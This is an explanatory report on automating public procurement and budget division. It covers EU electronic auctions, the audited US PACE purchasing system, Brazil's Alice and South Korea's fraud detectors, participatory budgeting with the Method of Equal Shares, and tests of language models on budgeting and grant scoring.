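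The calculation leaves out fairness. If the system wrongly rejects a small company's quote, the city may lose only 20 euros by paying the next supplier slightly more, while the company loses the whole order. If such errors fall mainly on new suppliers, the average cost can stay low even though the treatment is indefensible. The city could assign a higher cost to each error, but no data would settle how much higher. Comparing error rates between types of supplier in the sample would do more good. So would giving rejected companies a reason and a person to contact, because some of them will then find the system's errors for free.

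### Electronic auctions in Europe

No AI tool in the Open Contracting Partnership's inventory awards contracts, but simpler software has done so, or come close, for many years. In an electronic auction, companies lower their prices or improve other measurable parts of their bids while software re-ranks the bids.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) sets out the auction procedure. The contracting authority first evaluates every bid in full, using its published criteria and weights, and removes those that don't qualify. It then invites all remaining bidders at the same time, sending each one its evaluation result and the mathematical formula for the ranking. The auction can start no sooner than two working days after the invitations are sent. Bidders can see their own rank throughout, but not who their rivals are. After the auction closes, the authority must award the contract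 on the basis of the result.

For the cleaning contract, the board's quality points would stay fixed while the companies competed on price. Company B starts in the lead with 91.2 points. If C cuts its price from 495,000 to 450,000 euros, it takes the lead with 94.7. B can retake the lead with 94.9 by cutting its price to 441,000. The city then pays 29,000 euros less than B first asked, for the same cleaning plan. Nobody exercises judgement during the auction, but people set the quality points that determine how far B must cut its price.

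The European Union's procurement directive rules out auctions for intellectual work that software cannot rank, such as the design of buildings. An annex limits the auctioned features to those that a bidder can express in figures or percentages, so buyers have to judge any other features before the auction starts.

Electronic auctions can lower prices. Klátik, Sičáková-Beblavá and Beblavý studied 725 purchases by 32 public bodies between 2008 and 2010 in *Economic Effects of Electronic Auctions in Slovakia* and found average savings of 10 to 12%, though the auctions also cost money to introduce. A lower price at signing does not show that the city gets equally good work. The European Commission warns in its guidance that auctions may encourage buyers to focus too much on low prices. Companies can also agree beforehand who will win, and the software will rank their staged bids as if they were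 genuine.

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with a single regulation, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). To reduce awards based on price alone, the proposal would make a combination of price and quality the default, with a weight of at least 30% for quality, according to Politis' *EU Proposes Overhaul of Public Procurement Rules*. The proposal also provides for more automated checks of exclusion grounds, the legal reasons for barring a company. If it passes, automation in Europe may grow faster in eligibility checks than in choosing winners.

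### Small military purchases in the United States

The US military's supply agency has automated more of the purchasing process than an auction does. In 2004 it set up the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation system (PACE), which could collect quotes, choose a supplier and issue the order for purchases of up to $100,000. An internal guide said that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer". The system followed fixed rules, and one aim was to free staff for more complex contracts.

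The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) covers fiscal years 2008 to 2010. In that period the system, known as PACE, made 333,304 awards worth $1.5 billion without human involvement. Another 205,270 awards needed some human work, mostly because PACE had chosen a supplier but the award failed a check, usually on price.

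About 242,000 of the fully automated awards were for $3,000 or less and averaged roughly $820. The other 91,413 averaged about $14,400. Awards above $30,000 made up 12% of this second group and 45% of its total value. Based on the review calculation, a person should have reviewed those awards.

PACE instead applied the same percentage test to orders of every size to decide whether a price was reasonable. On a $90,000 item, the test allowed a difference of $22,500. The auditors considered this generally excessive and recommended different limits for different price ranges. They did not establish whether the agency had overpaid, or by how much.

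Checks after the award should have answered that question, but the agency's three supply centres handled them badly:

- The aviation centre picked expensive purchases for review. Its sample for September 2010 contained no PACE awards.
- At the centre for food, clothing and medical supplies, 27 of the 671 awards in the reports the auditors analysed came from PACE.
- The land and maritime centre did review PACE awards every month, but it compared unit prices without allowing for quantity. In one month the awards appeared to cost 80% more than comparable ones, and the review still reported no significant overpricing.

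So the agency was paying for reviews that could reveal very little about its largest automated process. During the audit, it ordered representative samples of PACE awards and regular reviews of the system, and began changing the price test.

Contracting officers, the officials with power to bind the government, had agreed once to let PACE use their signatures, and the system then signed orders without telling them. The auditors said this broke the law because an officer cannot approve a contract without knowing about it. The agency replied that officers only needed to know the system's rules.

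The audit also found a problem that a price limit cannot solve. PACE handled 15,462 high-priority requests, which took an average of 76 days from request to delivery. In one case, the agency took 73 days to order 360 elastic bandages costing $1,894. A mistake or delay in buying bandages can matter far more than their price, so a city choosing which decisions to automate should count the harm from a failed purchase as part of that purchase's value.

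### What the software leaves out today

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Master Solicitation for Automated Simplified Acquisitions* (2026) contains the current rules, which cover purchases up to the federal ceiling for simplified buying. Software considers only quotes that match the request exactly, so a supplier that offers an alternative product or adds a remark cannot win an automated award. A person handles purchases of products that need testing before full production.

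The software ranks qualifying quotes on price alone, apart from a few fixed adjustments. Ties go first to domestic products, then small businesses, then the fastest delivery, and finally whoever quoted first. A person evaluating the same kind of purchase has to consider price, delivery and past performance, so automation changes the criteria as well as who applies them. For example, offering a later delivery date does not disqualify a supplier, so a slow company could beat a faster one by quoting a dollar less.

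Another rule excludes companies that registered in the past 60 days and submit far more quotes than newcomers usually do. It also applies to manual awards. The rule probably keeps out firms that bid on everything and cannot deliver, but it could also exclude a capable new company, and an average cost per error would not show that unfairness.

The volume is still large. The Defense Logistics Agency had automated 85% of its requests for quotes by 2016, according to its *Doing Business With DLA* (2016). Perry (2025), in *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades*, reports about 151,311 automated awards worth $1.086 billion in the year to May 2024. A team of 30 ran the programme, and by the agency's account it would otherwise have needed more than 400 extra staff. That is fewer than 380 awards a year for each extra person, or one or two per working day, which is plausible if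 staff handle whole purchases by hand. Reviewing finished awards would take fewer people.

The Defense Logistics Agency automated 94% of 3.9 million orders, according to its *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report*. But nearly all of these were delivery orders, which call for goods under an existing contract, so the supplier had usually been chosen already.

AI recommendations are also most feasible for purchases from catalogues and existing contracts. Sanchez-Graells argues in *Digital procurement governance* that tools that recommend suppliers are largely limited to closed lists and electronic catalogues, because procurement must stay open and technically neutral. Chile has used such a catalogue for years. By 2014, more than 850 public bodies were placing about 810,000 orders a year on its national platform, at an average of some $2,200, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*.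 But a small number of suppliers earned much of the revenue, and a tool trained on those orders could easily send those suppliers more orders. Chile got prices up to 28% below the market without AI, through better rules that standardised products and made suppliers compete again.

### Alice and the South Korean detector

The best-documented AI tools help people decide what to inspect. Brazil's Alice checks federal purchases against about 40 types of risk and alerts auditors. According to the OECD, it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. The audits involved contracts worth 4.15 billion euros, an average of about 20 million per audit, so auditors were spending their time where a review is most likely to be worthwhile.

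The average audit time also fell from 400 days to eight. This could improve decisions as well as speed, because a 400-day audit will usually finish too late to stop a bad award, but an eight-day audit can stop one. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't show whether the short audits examine as much as the long ones did.

Alice's alerts led agencies to suspend or cancel bids worth about 1.5 billion euros between 2019 and 2022. That amount can't all be counted as savings, because the government may still have needed the goods and some alerts may have held up lawful purchases. To find out what Alice misses, auditors would have to examine a random sample of purchases that raised no alert.

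South Korea's bid-rigging detector evaluates about 60,000 purchases a year from more than 720 public bodies, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, and investigators use its scores to decide where to look. The fines are nearly 40 times its maintenance costs, which suggests that it is good value. That ratio could overstate the benefit, because it excludes the cost of building the system and, presumably, the investigators' wages, and investigators might have caught some of the cartels anyway. It could also understate the benefit, because if the detector deterred companies from colluding, fines would fall while the public saved more.

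People need to investigate the tenders that a collusion detector flags, even when the detector is accurate. The OECD cites research in which algorithms detected collusion with 81 to 95% accuracy. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time about both rigged and honest tenders, and 2% of 60,000 tenders are rigged. It correctly flags 1,080 rigged tenders but also flags 5,880 honest ones, so only about one flagged tender in six is rigged. The list is useful to an investigator, but automatically rejecting the bids on it would mostly reject honest ones.

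### Time saved on paperwork

Most of the other reported gains are in paperwork. South Korea's drafting system and the British Ministry of Defence's tool for contract plans both save a lot of time, but neither time figure measures whether the resulting contracts are better. Some figures describe only the size of the problem. For the US General Services Administration's tool for copying contract data, the Open Contracting Partnership inventory gives 45 to 60 minutes per contract, which is the time people take to enter the data, not the time the tool has saved. San Antonio's $135,000 is likewise an estimate of what the city was missing through untracked renewals and payment discounts before it tried an AI contract reader.

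Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reports results from two control offices in Brazil's Federal District whose staff learned to use free chatbots. Average processing time fell by 50% in one office and by 18.2% in the other, which saved a little over three days per case from a starting average of almost 18. Gomes attributes the gains to a structured training method that takes 20 hours when taught as a course.

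Gomes designed the method, taught it and managed both units, and there was no comparison office. The first office's baseline year also included an emergency batch of cases close to their legal deadlines, so results might have improved the following year even without the method. The second office produced 85% more technical reports and analysed matters worth $94.8 million, but that sum is the value of the matters, not savings. Producing more reports in less time may or may not have improved oversight.

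Evidence about decisions would have to come from prices, deliveries and complaints. The Defense Logistics Agency found that 94% of the spending it sampled was at or below commercial prices. But for weapon-system hardware, it sampled only 3% of spending, and about 72% had no commercial equivalent for comparison. The figures also combine automated and manual purchases. An agency with this many small orders could send a random share of comparable ones to human buyers, then compare prices, delivery times and how often the goods were wrong between the two groups.

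## Automating the division of a budget

It is much harder to check afterwards whether a budget was divided well than whether a purchase was fairly priced. An agency can compare what it paid for soap with the market price, but a council that funds a library instead of a road never finds out what the road would have been worth. Software can do the arithmetic, often with old, simple methods, but somebody first has to decide what counts as value.

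### Formulas and rankings

The simplest method is a fixed formula. Suppose a city has 1 million euros for youth clubs in two districts. North has 60% of the city's children but 30% of its poor children, and South has the rest. The council gives 70% of the weight to the number of children and 30% to the number of poor children. North's share is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%, or 510,000 euros, and South gets 490,000. With equal weights, North would get 450,000 and South 550,000.

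Either district can redo this calculation, but an error in the formula affects everyone whose circumstances it misdescribes. The OECD's *AI in public financial management* gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments that used automated rules and no AI. From 2016, it compared the income people had reported each fortnight with an average of their annual income, and treated differences as overpayments. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to owe money. The scheme sent 470,000 incorrect debt notices, worth 775 million euros. A grant formula could make a similar mistake if it used a seaside town's average annual population and ignored the extra cost of collecting rubbish in August.

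Formulas work best for money that a city can divide into any amounts. They are less useful for construction, because a half-built bridge is useless. For such projects, a city can estimate each one's value, rank them by value divided by cost, and fund them in that order until no more fit the budget.

Suppose a city has 10 million euros and three possible projects. Officials have given each project points for benefits such as shorter journeys and better health.

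| Project | Cost (million euros) | Value (points) | Points per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 |

Under the ranking, the city funds A first. The remaining 4 million is not enough for B or C, so the city gets 9 points. If it had funded B and C instead, it would have spent exactly 10 million and got 13.5 points.

Ranking would give the best result if the city could build part of a project. It would fund A and four-fifths of B, for 14.6 points. Ranking also works well for many small projects, because little money is left unspent. It can fall far short of the best result when each project takes up a large part of the budget.

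### Choosing the best combination

Optimisation compares whole combinations of projects. Let vᵢ be the value of project i and cᵢ its cost, and let xᵢ be 1 if the city funds the project and 0 if it doesn't. With a total budget of T, the task is to

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, while keeping Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ T.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. Three projects can be combined in only eight ways and 30 in more than a billion, but standard software can usually find the best combination quickly. The city can also add conditions, such as at least one project in every district.

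The best combination depends on the points. Suppose project A is in a poor district, and the council multiplies A's value by a weight so that benefits there count for more. At a weight of 1.5, A ties with B and C combined at 13.5. Above 1.5, the software funds A alone, so whoever chooses between a weight of 1.4 and a weight of 1.6 decides whether the poor district gets 6 million euros or nothing.

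Choosing the weight is a political decision. Councillors could make it in a public meeting, but an analyst could also make it on a settings page before the council sees anything. The council would then approve a list of projects without knowing that a different weight would have produced a different list.

Whether the city can keep unspent money also affects which projects are best, though this is easier to miss. The optimisation gives unspent money no value, which makes sense if the city loses whatever it hasn't spent by December. But if the city could keep the 4 million left over from A and spend it next year as efficiently as on C, the least efficient of the three projects, it would gain another 5.2 points. With the original values, A would then bring 14.2 points in total, compared with 13.5 for B and C together.

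### Turning residents' votes into funded projects

A city can also let residents supply the values through participatory budgeting. Residents propose projects and vote on them, and the city funds the winners from a fixed sum. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. MacRae (2025) reports in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* that Poland now has more than half of Europe's schemes and that its law requires one in every major city.

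Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide to an alternative rule, compares the two rules using an example with 11 voters and a budget of 1,100 euros. Voters can support as many projects as they like.

| Project | Cost (euros) | Votes | Most votes | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | 700 | 7 | Funded | Funded |
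| Outdoor gym | 400 | 6 | Funded | |
| Park | 250 | 5 | | |
| Playground | 200 | 4 | | Funded |
| Children's library | 100 | 3 | | Funded |

Under the usual rule, the bike path and the gym use up the budget. Everyone who voted for the gym also voted for the bike path, so seven people decide how to spend all the money and the other four get nothing.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 100 euros of virtual money. A project can win only if its supporters have enough left to pay for it:

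1. The bike path has the most votes. Its seven supporters pay 100 euros each and have nothing left.
2. The gym's supporters have all spent their money, so the gym is out. Only two of the park's five supporters have any left, and their 200 euros will not cover it.
3. The playground's four supporters pay 50 euros each.
4. Three of those four also want the library, and they pay 33.33 euros each.

All 11 voters get something they voted for, and the city spends 1,000 of its 1,100 euros. If some of a project's supporters cannot afford an equal share of the cost, they pay what they have and the others cover the rest. A supporter who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote.

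A single ballot can change most of the projects that the Method of Equal Shares funds. If one voter switches from the bike path to the gym, the method funds the gym, the park and the playground, so two of the three winners are different. The usual rule would still fund the bike path and the gym.

In real elections, the basic method spends only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore add a second procedure to spend more of it. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of voting rules, finds that the method nearly always needs one. A common procedure raises every voter's virtual share a little, reruns the calculation, and repeats until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget.

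Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, was the first to use the method, in April 2023. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) reports that 6,586 people voted on 64 environmental projects, with 1 million zloty (about 220,000 euros) to spend. The virtual share rose from about 151 to 313 zloty per voter, and 30 projects won. Eighteen percent of voters got none of the projects they had chosen, compared with 28% under the usual rule. About half had voted for only one project, which limits how much any rule could help them. The team that made the comparison included inventors of the method but published the full calculation for others to check.

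Supporters of a losing project could see exactly why it lost. One project in Wieliczka cost 50,000 zloty, and its supporters had 49,998 left. The gap was probably this small because of how the calculation ends, not because of bad luck. The winners had already used all but 4,921 zloty of the real budget. One more small increase in the virtual shares would have funded this project and exceeded the budget, so the calculation stopped just before that.

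*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) applied the method to 35 past votes. The method did better than the usual rule on every measure of fairness in the study, but total voter satisfaction was slightly lower.

Aarau in Switzerland also used the method in 2023, to divide 50,000 francs. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* explains that each voter distributed 10 points among at least three projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method funded 17 of the 33 projects, while the usual rule would have funded seven. The method did not fund a "wild bees' paradise" that a third of voters had supported, because it would have taken 40% of the budget. The method can spread money more widely, but it makes expensive projects hard to fund even when they are popular.

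People also adapt their proposals to the rule. Aarau had told residents that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. Pournaras and colleagues found that the average proposal there was for 14% of the budget, about half the usual share in 345 earlier votes under the standard rule. Differences between the cities may explain some of that gap, but it is what one would expect if proposers had taken the rule into account.

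In Poland, the projects that win the vote go into the council's annual budget resolution, and the council may not remove or substantially change them (Moll, 2025). Councillors still give final approval to the budget, but for these projects it is close to a formality. The important human decisions come earlier, when the city sets the sum, picks the voting rule and decides which projects may go on the ballot. In Aarau, residents proposed 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot.

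Participatory budgeting in Poland is therefore closer to full automation than anything in the Open Contracting Partnership's inventory, and it does not need AI. It is easier to defend than most automation because residents supplied the values and anyone can redo the calculation. The sums are also small. The method's website lists three city elections under *Election Results*, and the largest budget was 1.07 million zloty.

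### Language models with a budget to spend

A language model could choose projects from written descriptions, without a formula or a vote. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this skill with an invented purchasing task. Each model got a budget and a menu of deals, and had to buy equipment that would support as many workers as possible. A deal might offer two units of one product and three of another for 2 dollars. Some deals had a minimum quantity or an upfront fee.

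Each model received the products' prices but not their effectiveness, which it had 100 attempts to estimate. After each attempt, the feedback was either the number of workers the plan would support or a notice that the plan was over budget. The model's score was its best plan's result as a percentage of the best possible result.

Products in the same category could replace each other, but a plan needed something from every category. With two categories, the number of workers a plan supported was the square root of the two categories' effectiveness totals multiplied together. Totals of 4 and 9 would support six workers, while totals of 13 and 0 would support none. Spending the whole budget on the best bargains could therefore support no workers if those bargains were all in one category.

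The hardest version had 100 products in ten categories. These are the average scores over 12 runs:

| Model | Reasoning model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Yes | 99.6 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 75.6 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 49.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 33.6 |
| GPT-4o | No | 9.0 |

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, stayed within the budget more often than other models and left less of it unspent. Intermediate steps should help most with this part of the task because it is pure arithmetic. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, beat the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hardest version of the task.

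Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in November 2025, found the best possible plan in eight of the 12 hardest runs. Newer models are stronger, so this task is probably close to solved. A score of 75 would still be poor for a public buyer, because it means getting a quarter less than the best possible plan would provide for the same money.

Cities don't need a language model for the arithmetic. Fish and colleagues used ordinary optimisation software to calculate the best possible plans, and it took almost no time on a laptop. The software needed each product's effectiveness as an input, while the models had to discover it. A city can't make 100 trial purchases to discover the value of a library. It would do better to have a language model extract costs and conditions from the proposals, have officials check them, and let the optimisation software find the best combination.

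In a more political test by the same researchers, models assigned tasks to the workers of an invented company over 30 rounds. The models had two conflicting goals, to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in pay, and no instructions on how to weigh them. Equal pay would have cost the company roughly 30% of its revenue. On a scale from 0 (favouring equality) to 1 (favouring revenue), GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.69.

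If a city tells a model to divide money "fairly and efficiently" and the council hasn't said how much weight to give each goal, the model has to decide. A routine upgrade from one Gemini model to the next could then move money between districts without any change in policy. Claude 4.1 Opus was inconsistent across its own runs, which all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. These scores come from a scenario about an invented company and can't predict how a model would divide a public budget, but they are a good reason to write the weights down and to repeat old cases after every upgrade.

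*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) comes closer to real budgets by having a language model select community projects within a budget. In one part of the test, the model uses written comments or data about the community to infer what residents want. This could help when few people vote, but it could also miss needs that the data doesn't show, as the statistics behind the Istanbul kindergarten did.

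Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, use language models to design the voting rule and leave the choice of projects to residents' ballots. An evolutionary search generates rules, keeps the better ones and varies them. It aims for both high total benefit and fairness. Earlier research has proved that these can conflict, so somebody still has to choose the balance. For a council, this is a more promising use than having a model pick the projects, because councillors could examine one rule before the vote and apply it to everyone. They should adopt a rule only if they can explain it to the supporters of a losing project.

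### How governments use AI in budgeting

Governments mainly use AI for forecasts and checks before dividing the money. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), a paper for budget officials, mentions research on AI that could reallocate spending as the economy changes, but identified no governments using it. Slides from October 2025 by PEMPAL (2025), a network of public finance officials, show expected uses of AI in almost all areas but actual uses in only a few. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund was still advising finance ministries on how to plan for such technologies, according to Global Government Forum's *Emerging tech's potential for public financial management examined in IMF paper* (2026).

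The OECD gives several examples of AI already in use:

- South Korea's dBrain+ combines data from 63 systems in 46 institutions to identify financial risks and inform spending decisions.
- Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs simulates how much each veteran will receive in benefits, and for how long, to estimate the cost of policies.
- Sweden's financial management authority forecasts economic growth and shows how much each variable affected the forecast.
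- Brazil's treasury sorts local governments' spending into standard categories. This used to take 1,000 hours and now takes eight, with over 97% accuracy.

France's tax agency comes closer to influencing who gets help. It gives financial advice to municipalities that seem to be heading for trouble, and it has trained a model to find them earlier. In a 2022 test on 2,500 municipalities, the model flagged about 1,000 as being in difficulty, including around 170 that the agency's previous algorithm had not flagged. Some of those 170 may have been false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm because the municipality only gets advice it didn't need.

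Finance ministries have been cautious about prescriptive AI, which recommends what to do. The OECD's *AI in Government* warns that it could shift accountability and oversight. Even forecasts can be hard to defend, because the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. A council can question an official's assumption that energy prices will rise by 4%, but would find it much harder to question a forecast that nobody can break down into assumptions. Sweden's tool partly addresses this by showing which variables affected the result, but it doesn't show whether those variables should have affected it.

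### Forecasts that repeat past underfunding

A forecast can be accurate and still lead to an unfair budget. Suppose two districts each need 5 million euros a year for road repairs, but the city has always given 4 million to North and 2 million to South. A model trained on past spending predicts the same split. If the city follows the forecast, the prediction comes true, and the city trains next year's model on that spending. If spending in both districts grows by 3% a year, the gap grows from 2 million to about 2.7 million in ten years.

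Testing the model against actual spending would not reveal the problem, because South did spend 2 million. The city has to measure need separately, for example by the condition of the roads or the length of the repair backlog. Even a separate measure can be biased. For example, counting complaints about potholes will favour districts where people know whom to call.

The OECD warns that skewed data can affect who receives public funds, but its main evidence comes from bank lending. This effect is plausible enough for a city to check for it now. The city could start by listing the services whose forecasts rely only on past spending and asking each department what it had to leave undone.

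### Departments that game the inputs

That question also encourages departments to exaggerate. They already ask for more than they expect to need, and a scoring tool gives them more numbers to adjust. If the tool gives points for jobs, departments will soon claim that every project creates them. If next year's budget depends on this year's spending, departments have a reason to spend whatever is left in December, and a model trained on spending records will treat that spending as need.

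In the example with 10 million euros, small changes are enough to alter the result:

| Change to the original figures | Funded | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| None | B and C | 13.5 |
| A's value becomes 14 because it serves a poor district | A | 14 |
| A's value becomes 14, and C's department claims 7.1 points instead of 6.5 | B and C | 14.1 |
| A's department gives its cost as 5 million instead of 6 | A and B | 16 |
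| The budget is 9 million | A | 9 |
| The budget is 11 million | A and B | 16 |

C's department needs to exaggerate by only 9% to cancel the extra weight that the council gave to the poor district. A's department can win by leaving out 1 million of its costs, and the city will find out after construction has begun. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it tends to select the projects with the most favourable estimates, including those that are favourable by mistake.

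The best defence against gaming is to keep each department's old estimates and compare them with what happened. If a department's projects usually cost 20% more than it said, the city can add 20% to its next estimate. Costs are easy to check this way, but benefits are harder, so somebody outside the department should score the benefits. The city should not keep the weights secret, even though that would also make gaming harder, because the council and residents could not check the result.

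### What the council should see

A council that receives only the final list can accept it or start again. To make a real choice, it needs to see the inputs that could change the list:

- the weights, who set them, and the point at which a different project would win
- each project's cost and value as a range, with the name of whoever supplied the estimate
- the department's record on earlier estimates
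- unmet need alongside past spending
- the next-best combination, and what the city would fund with slightly more or less money

The last item can be surprising. In the example, A gets funding with a budget of 9 million euros, loses it with 10 million and gets it again with 11 million. C gets funding with 10 million and loses it when the budget goes up. Each result is the best one for that budget, but a councillor from C's district would reasonably ask why the district's project was dropped when the budget grew. If the council can see how close the options are, it might decide to find another 1 million, delay a project, or fund C to honour a promise that nobody had entered into the software.

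With 200 projects, councillors could not read about every possible change to the inputs. Staff could vary each input within a realistic range and report only the changes that alter which projects get funded. If a language model supplied any of the inputs, staff should also run it several times with the same instructions. If the differences between its answers would change which projects get funded, people should score the affected projects before the council votes.

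## Using AI to evaluate bids

Small changes to the inputs can alter which projects a council funds and which company wins the work. Suppose a city wants a company to maintain its school buildings, and gives quality 60% of the weight and price 40%. The evaluation board marks quality out of 100. As before, a bid's price points are the lowest price divided by its own price, multiplied here by 40.

| Bid | Price (million euros) | Quality mark | Quality points | Price points | Total |
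|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 80 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 88.0 |
| Y | 1.2 | 90 | 54.0 | 33.3 | 87.3 |

X wins, but Y would have won with 88.5 if the board had given it two more marks for quality. If staff training accounts for 20 of the 100 quality marks and the board grades it from 0 to 5, each grade is worth four marks, so misreading one paragraph about training can change which bidder wins.

Even a careful scorer would often get this wrong. Suppose the correct marks are 80 and 90, and the scorer's errors are random, with about two-thirds of marks within 3 points of the correct one. Y would then win about 40% of the time. An AI tool could reduce these errors or add to them. Some of its outputs are much easier to check than others.

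### Checking that bids are complete

The board first has to establish which bids it may consider. A language model can look for each required document, even if a company has given the file an odd name, and copy out details such as the expiry date of an insurance certificate. A fixed rule can then compare that date with the deadline. An official can quickly check every proposed rejection, because there are usually few and each concerns a particular document. Wrongly accepted documents are harder to spot, so the official should also open a sample of the accepted documents and all of the likely winner's.

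Wrongly rejecting one bid can change which of the other bidders wins. Suppose company Z offers to do the work for 800,000 euros but gets only 50 for quality. Z has the lowest price, so X's price points fall to 32 and Y's to 26.7. Y wins with 80.7 points, ahead of X with 80.0 and Z with 70.0. If the software rejects Z over a missing form, X wins again, although neither X's bid nor Y's has changed.

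*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how Portugal used AI for this kind of checking on about 80,000 citizens' claims for energy-saving home improvements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the supporting documents, about 11 per claim. Software then compared details such as the invoice total with what the applicant had entered on the form. Reviewers could skip the items that matched and had to check the others by hand.

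Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%. In a test on 200 claims, 88% of roughly 7,000 fields were correct. That leaves about four errors per claim, but most were slips that a reviewer would notice, such as a misspelling or a false alarm. The tool rarely made the most dangerous error, which is passing a real discrepancy. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, though the tool may not explain all of the fall.

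Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026), in *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, study software for the more basic task of deciding whether a document is a valid offer. They use 200 documents from purchases by a German public university. Only 35% are valid offers, so a program that always answered no would be right 65% of the time. A buyer should ask for that baseline whenever a supplier quotes an accuracy figure for a completeness check.

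### Extracting claims and matching them to the criteria

Next, the board has to find out what each company promises. A language model can list the promises in a long maintenance plan, such as two electricians on call, heating repairs within four hours and 20 hours of training a year. If the model gives the page number and exact wording for each promise, software can confirm that the wording is in the bid, and an official can check the context in seconds.

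Omissions take much longer to find. George Mason University describes a hypothetical competition with 20 bids of several hundred pages each, in which a losing company complains that the AI summary left out its main technical advantages. A city can reduce this risk by having bidders list on a form the pages where they address each criterion, so that an official can compare those pages with the tool's list. Reading one bid in full would also give the board an idea of how much the tool leaves out.

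A second Portuguese system summarised applications of more than 50 pages from companies that wanted funding to expand abroad. Marques and colleagues compared its summaries with those reviewers had written without AI for 50 old applications. The average similarity was 0.77, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For 11 new applications, when reviewers had the tool, the similarity was 0.99. The researchers see this as a sign that the tool helps reviewers standardise their evaluations. More likely, reviewers kept the model's text almost word for word, so the higher score isn't evidence that the summaries were good.

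Matching a claim to a criterion takes more judgement. In the same programme, the model had to identify which of a company's planned activities qualified for funding and classify each as marketing or organisational. Across 764 old applications, its labels for the type of activity matched the reviewers' labels about 70% of the time, and matched the applicants' own labels more often.

The model agreed with eight reviewers on whether activities qualified 58% to 85% of the time, depending on the reviewer. But each reviewer accepted activities more often than the model agreed with that reviewer. One reviewer, for example, accepted 97% of activities, and the model agreed with 71% of that reviewer's decisions. If both rates cover the same activities, a rule that accepted everything would have matched each reviewer better than the model did.

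The tool can make this step easy to check by showing each published criterion next to the passage it matched. An official can then correct bad matches and delete any finding that has no criterion beside it.

### Marks, ranking and the draft report

Checking a mark proposed by a model takes most of the work of scoring. Even if the model proposes four out of five for training, with reasons, an official has to read the passage and the criterion to judge whether four is right. The UK's Government Commercial Agency recommends small groups of evaluators over a single person because groups bring a more balanced perspective. If such a group has already settled its own marks, a very different mark from a model could be a good reason to reread a passage.

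Ranking is only arithmetic, so a spreadsheet should do it, and an official can check it in a minute.

A language model is more useful for drafting the report, which turns the board's marks and notes into reasons for the award. But it can write a convincing reason for any mark, including a wrong one, so an official should be able to trace every strength and weakness in the draft to the board's notes and to a page in the bid. The law firm K&L Gates, which advises local governments in Western Australia, writes on Mondaq that officials must be able to explain their reasoning independently of the tool's output.

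### Tests on grants and research proposals

The most detailed tests of AI scoring use research proposals, which experts mark against criteria much as a board marks bids. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The applications were confidential, so the models had to run offline, which ruled out the leading commercial ones. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, marked each application ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the marks.

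They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two scorers put the applications in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Gemma's correlation with the average reviewer mark was 0.26. Comparisons with individual people are more informative:

| People | Correlation with Gemma | Correlation with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Funding panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

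Gemma agreed with reviewers almost as closely as they agreed with each other. It did much worse on the same comparison with panel members, but they had seen the reviewers' marks and comments first, which probably made them agree more with each other. The models were given only two sections of each application, so a current model with the full text might do better.

Using Gemma's marks to choose between two applications would match the reviewers' preference 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such marks to find the weakest applications or to replace one of several reviewers, but not to replace experts at the final panel stage.

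An earlier test raises doubts about whether such models evaluate the proposal at all. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 Swedish medical grant applications from 1994. Gemma's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full text. They call the results "pattern-based guesses". A city could run a similar test on old bids by deleting everything except the summaries, and if the marks hardly change, the tool is not evaluating the plans.

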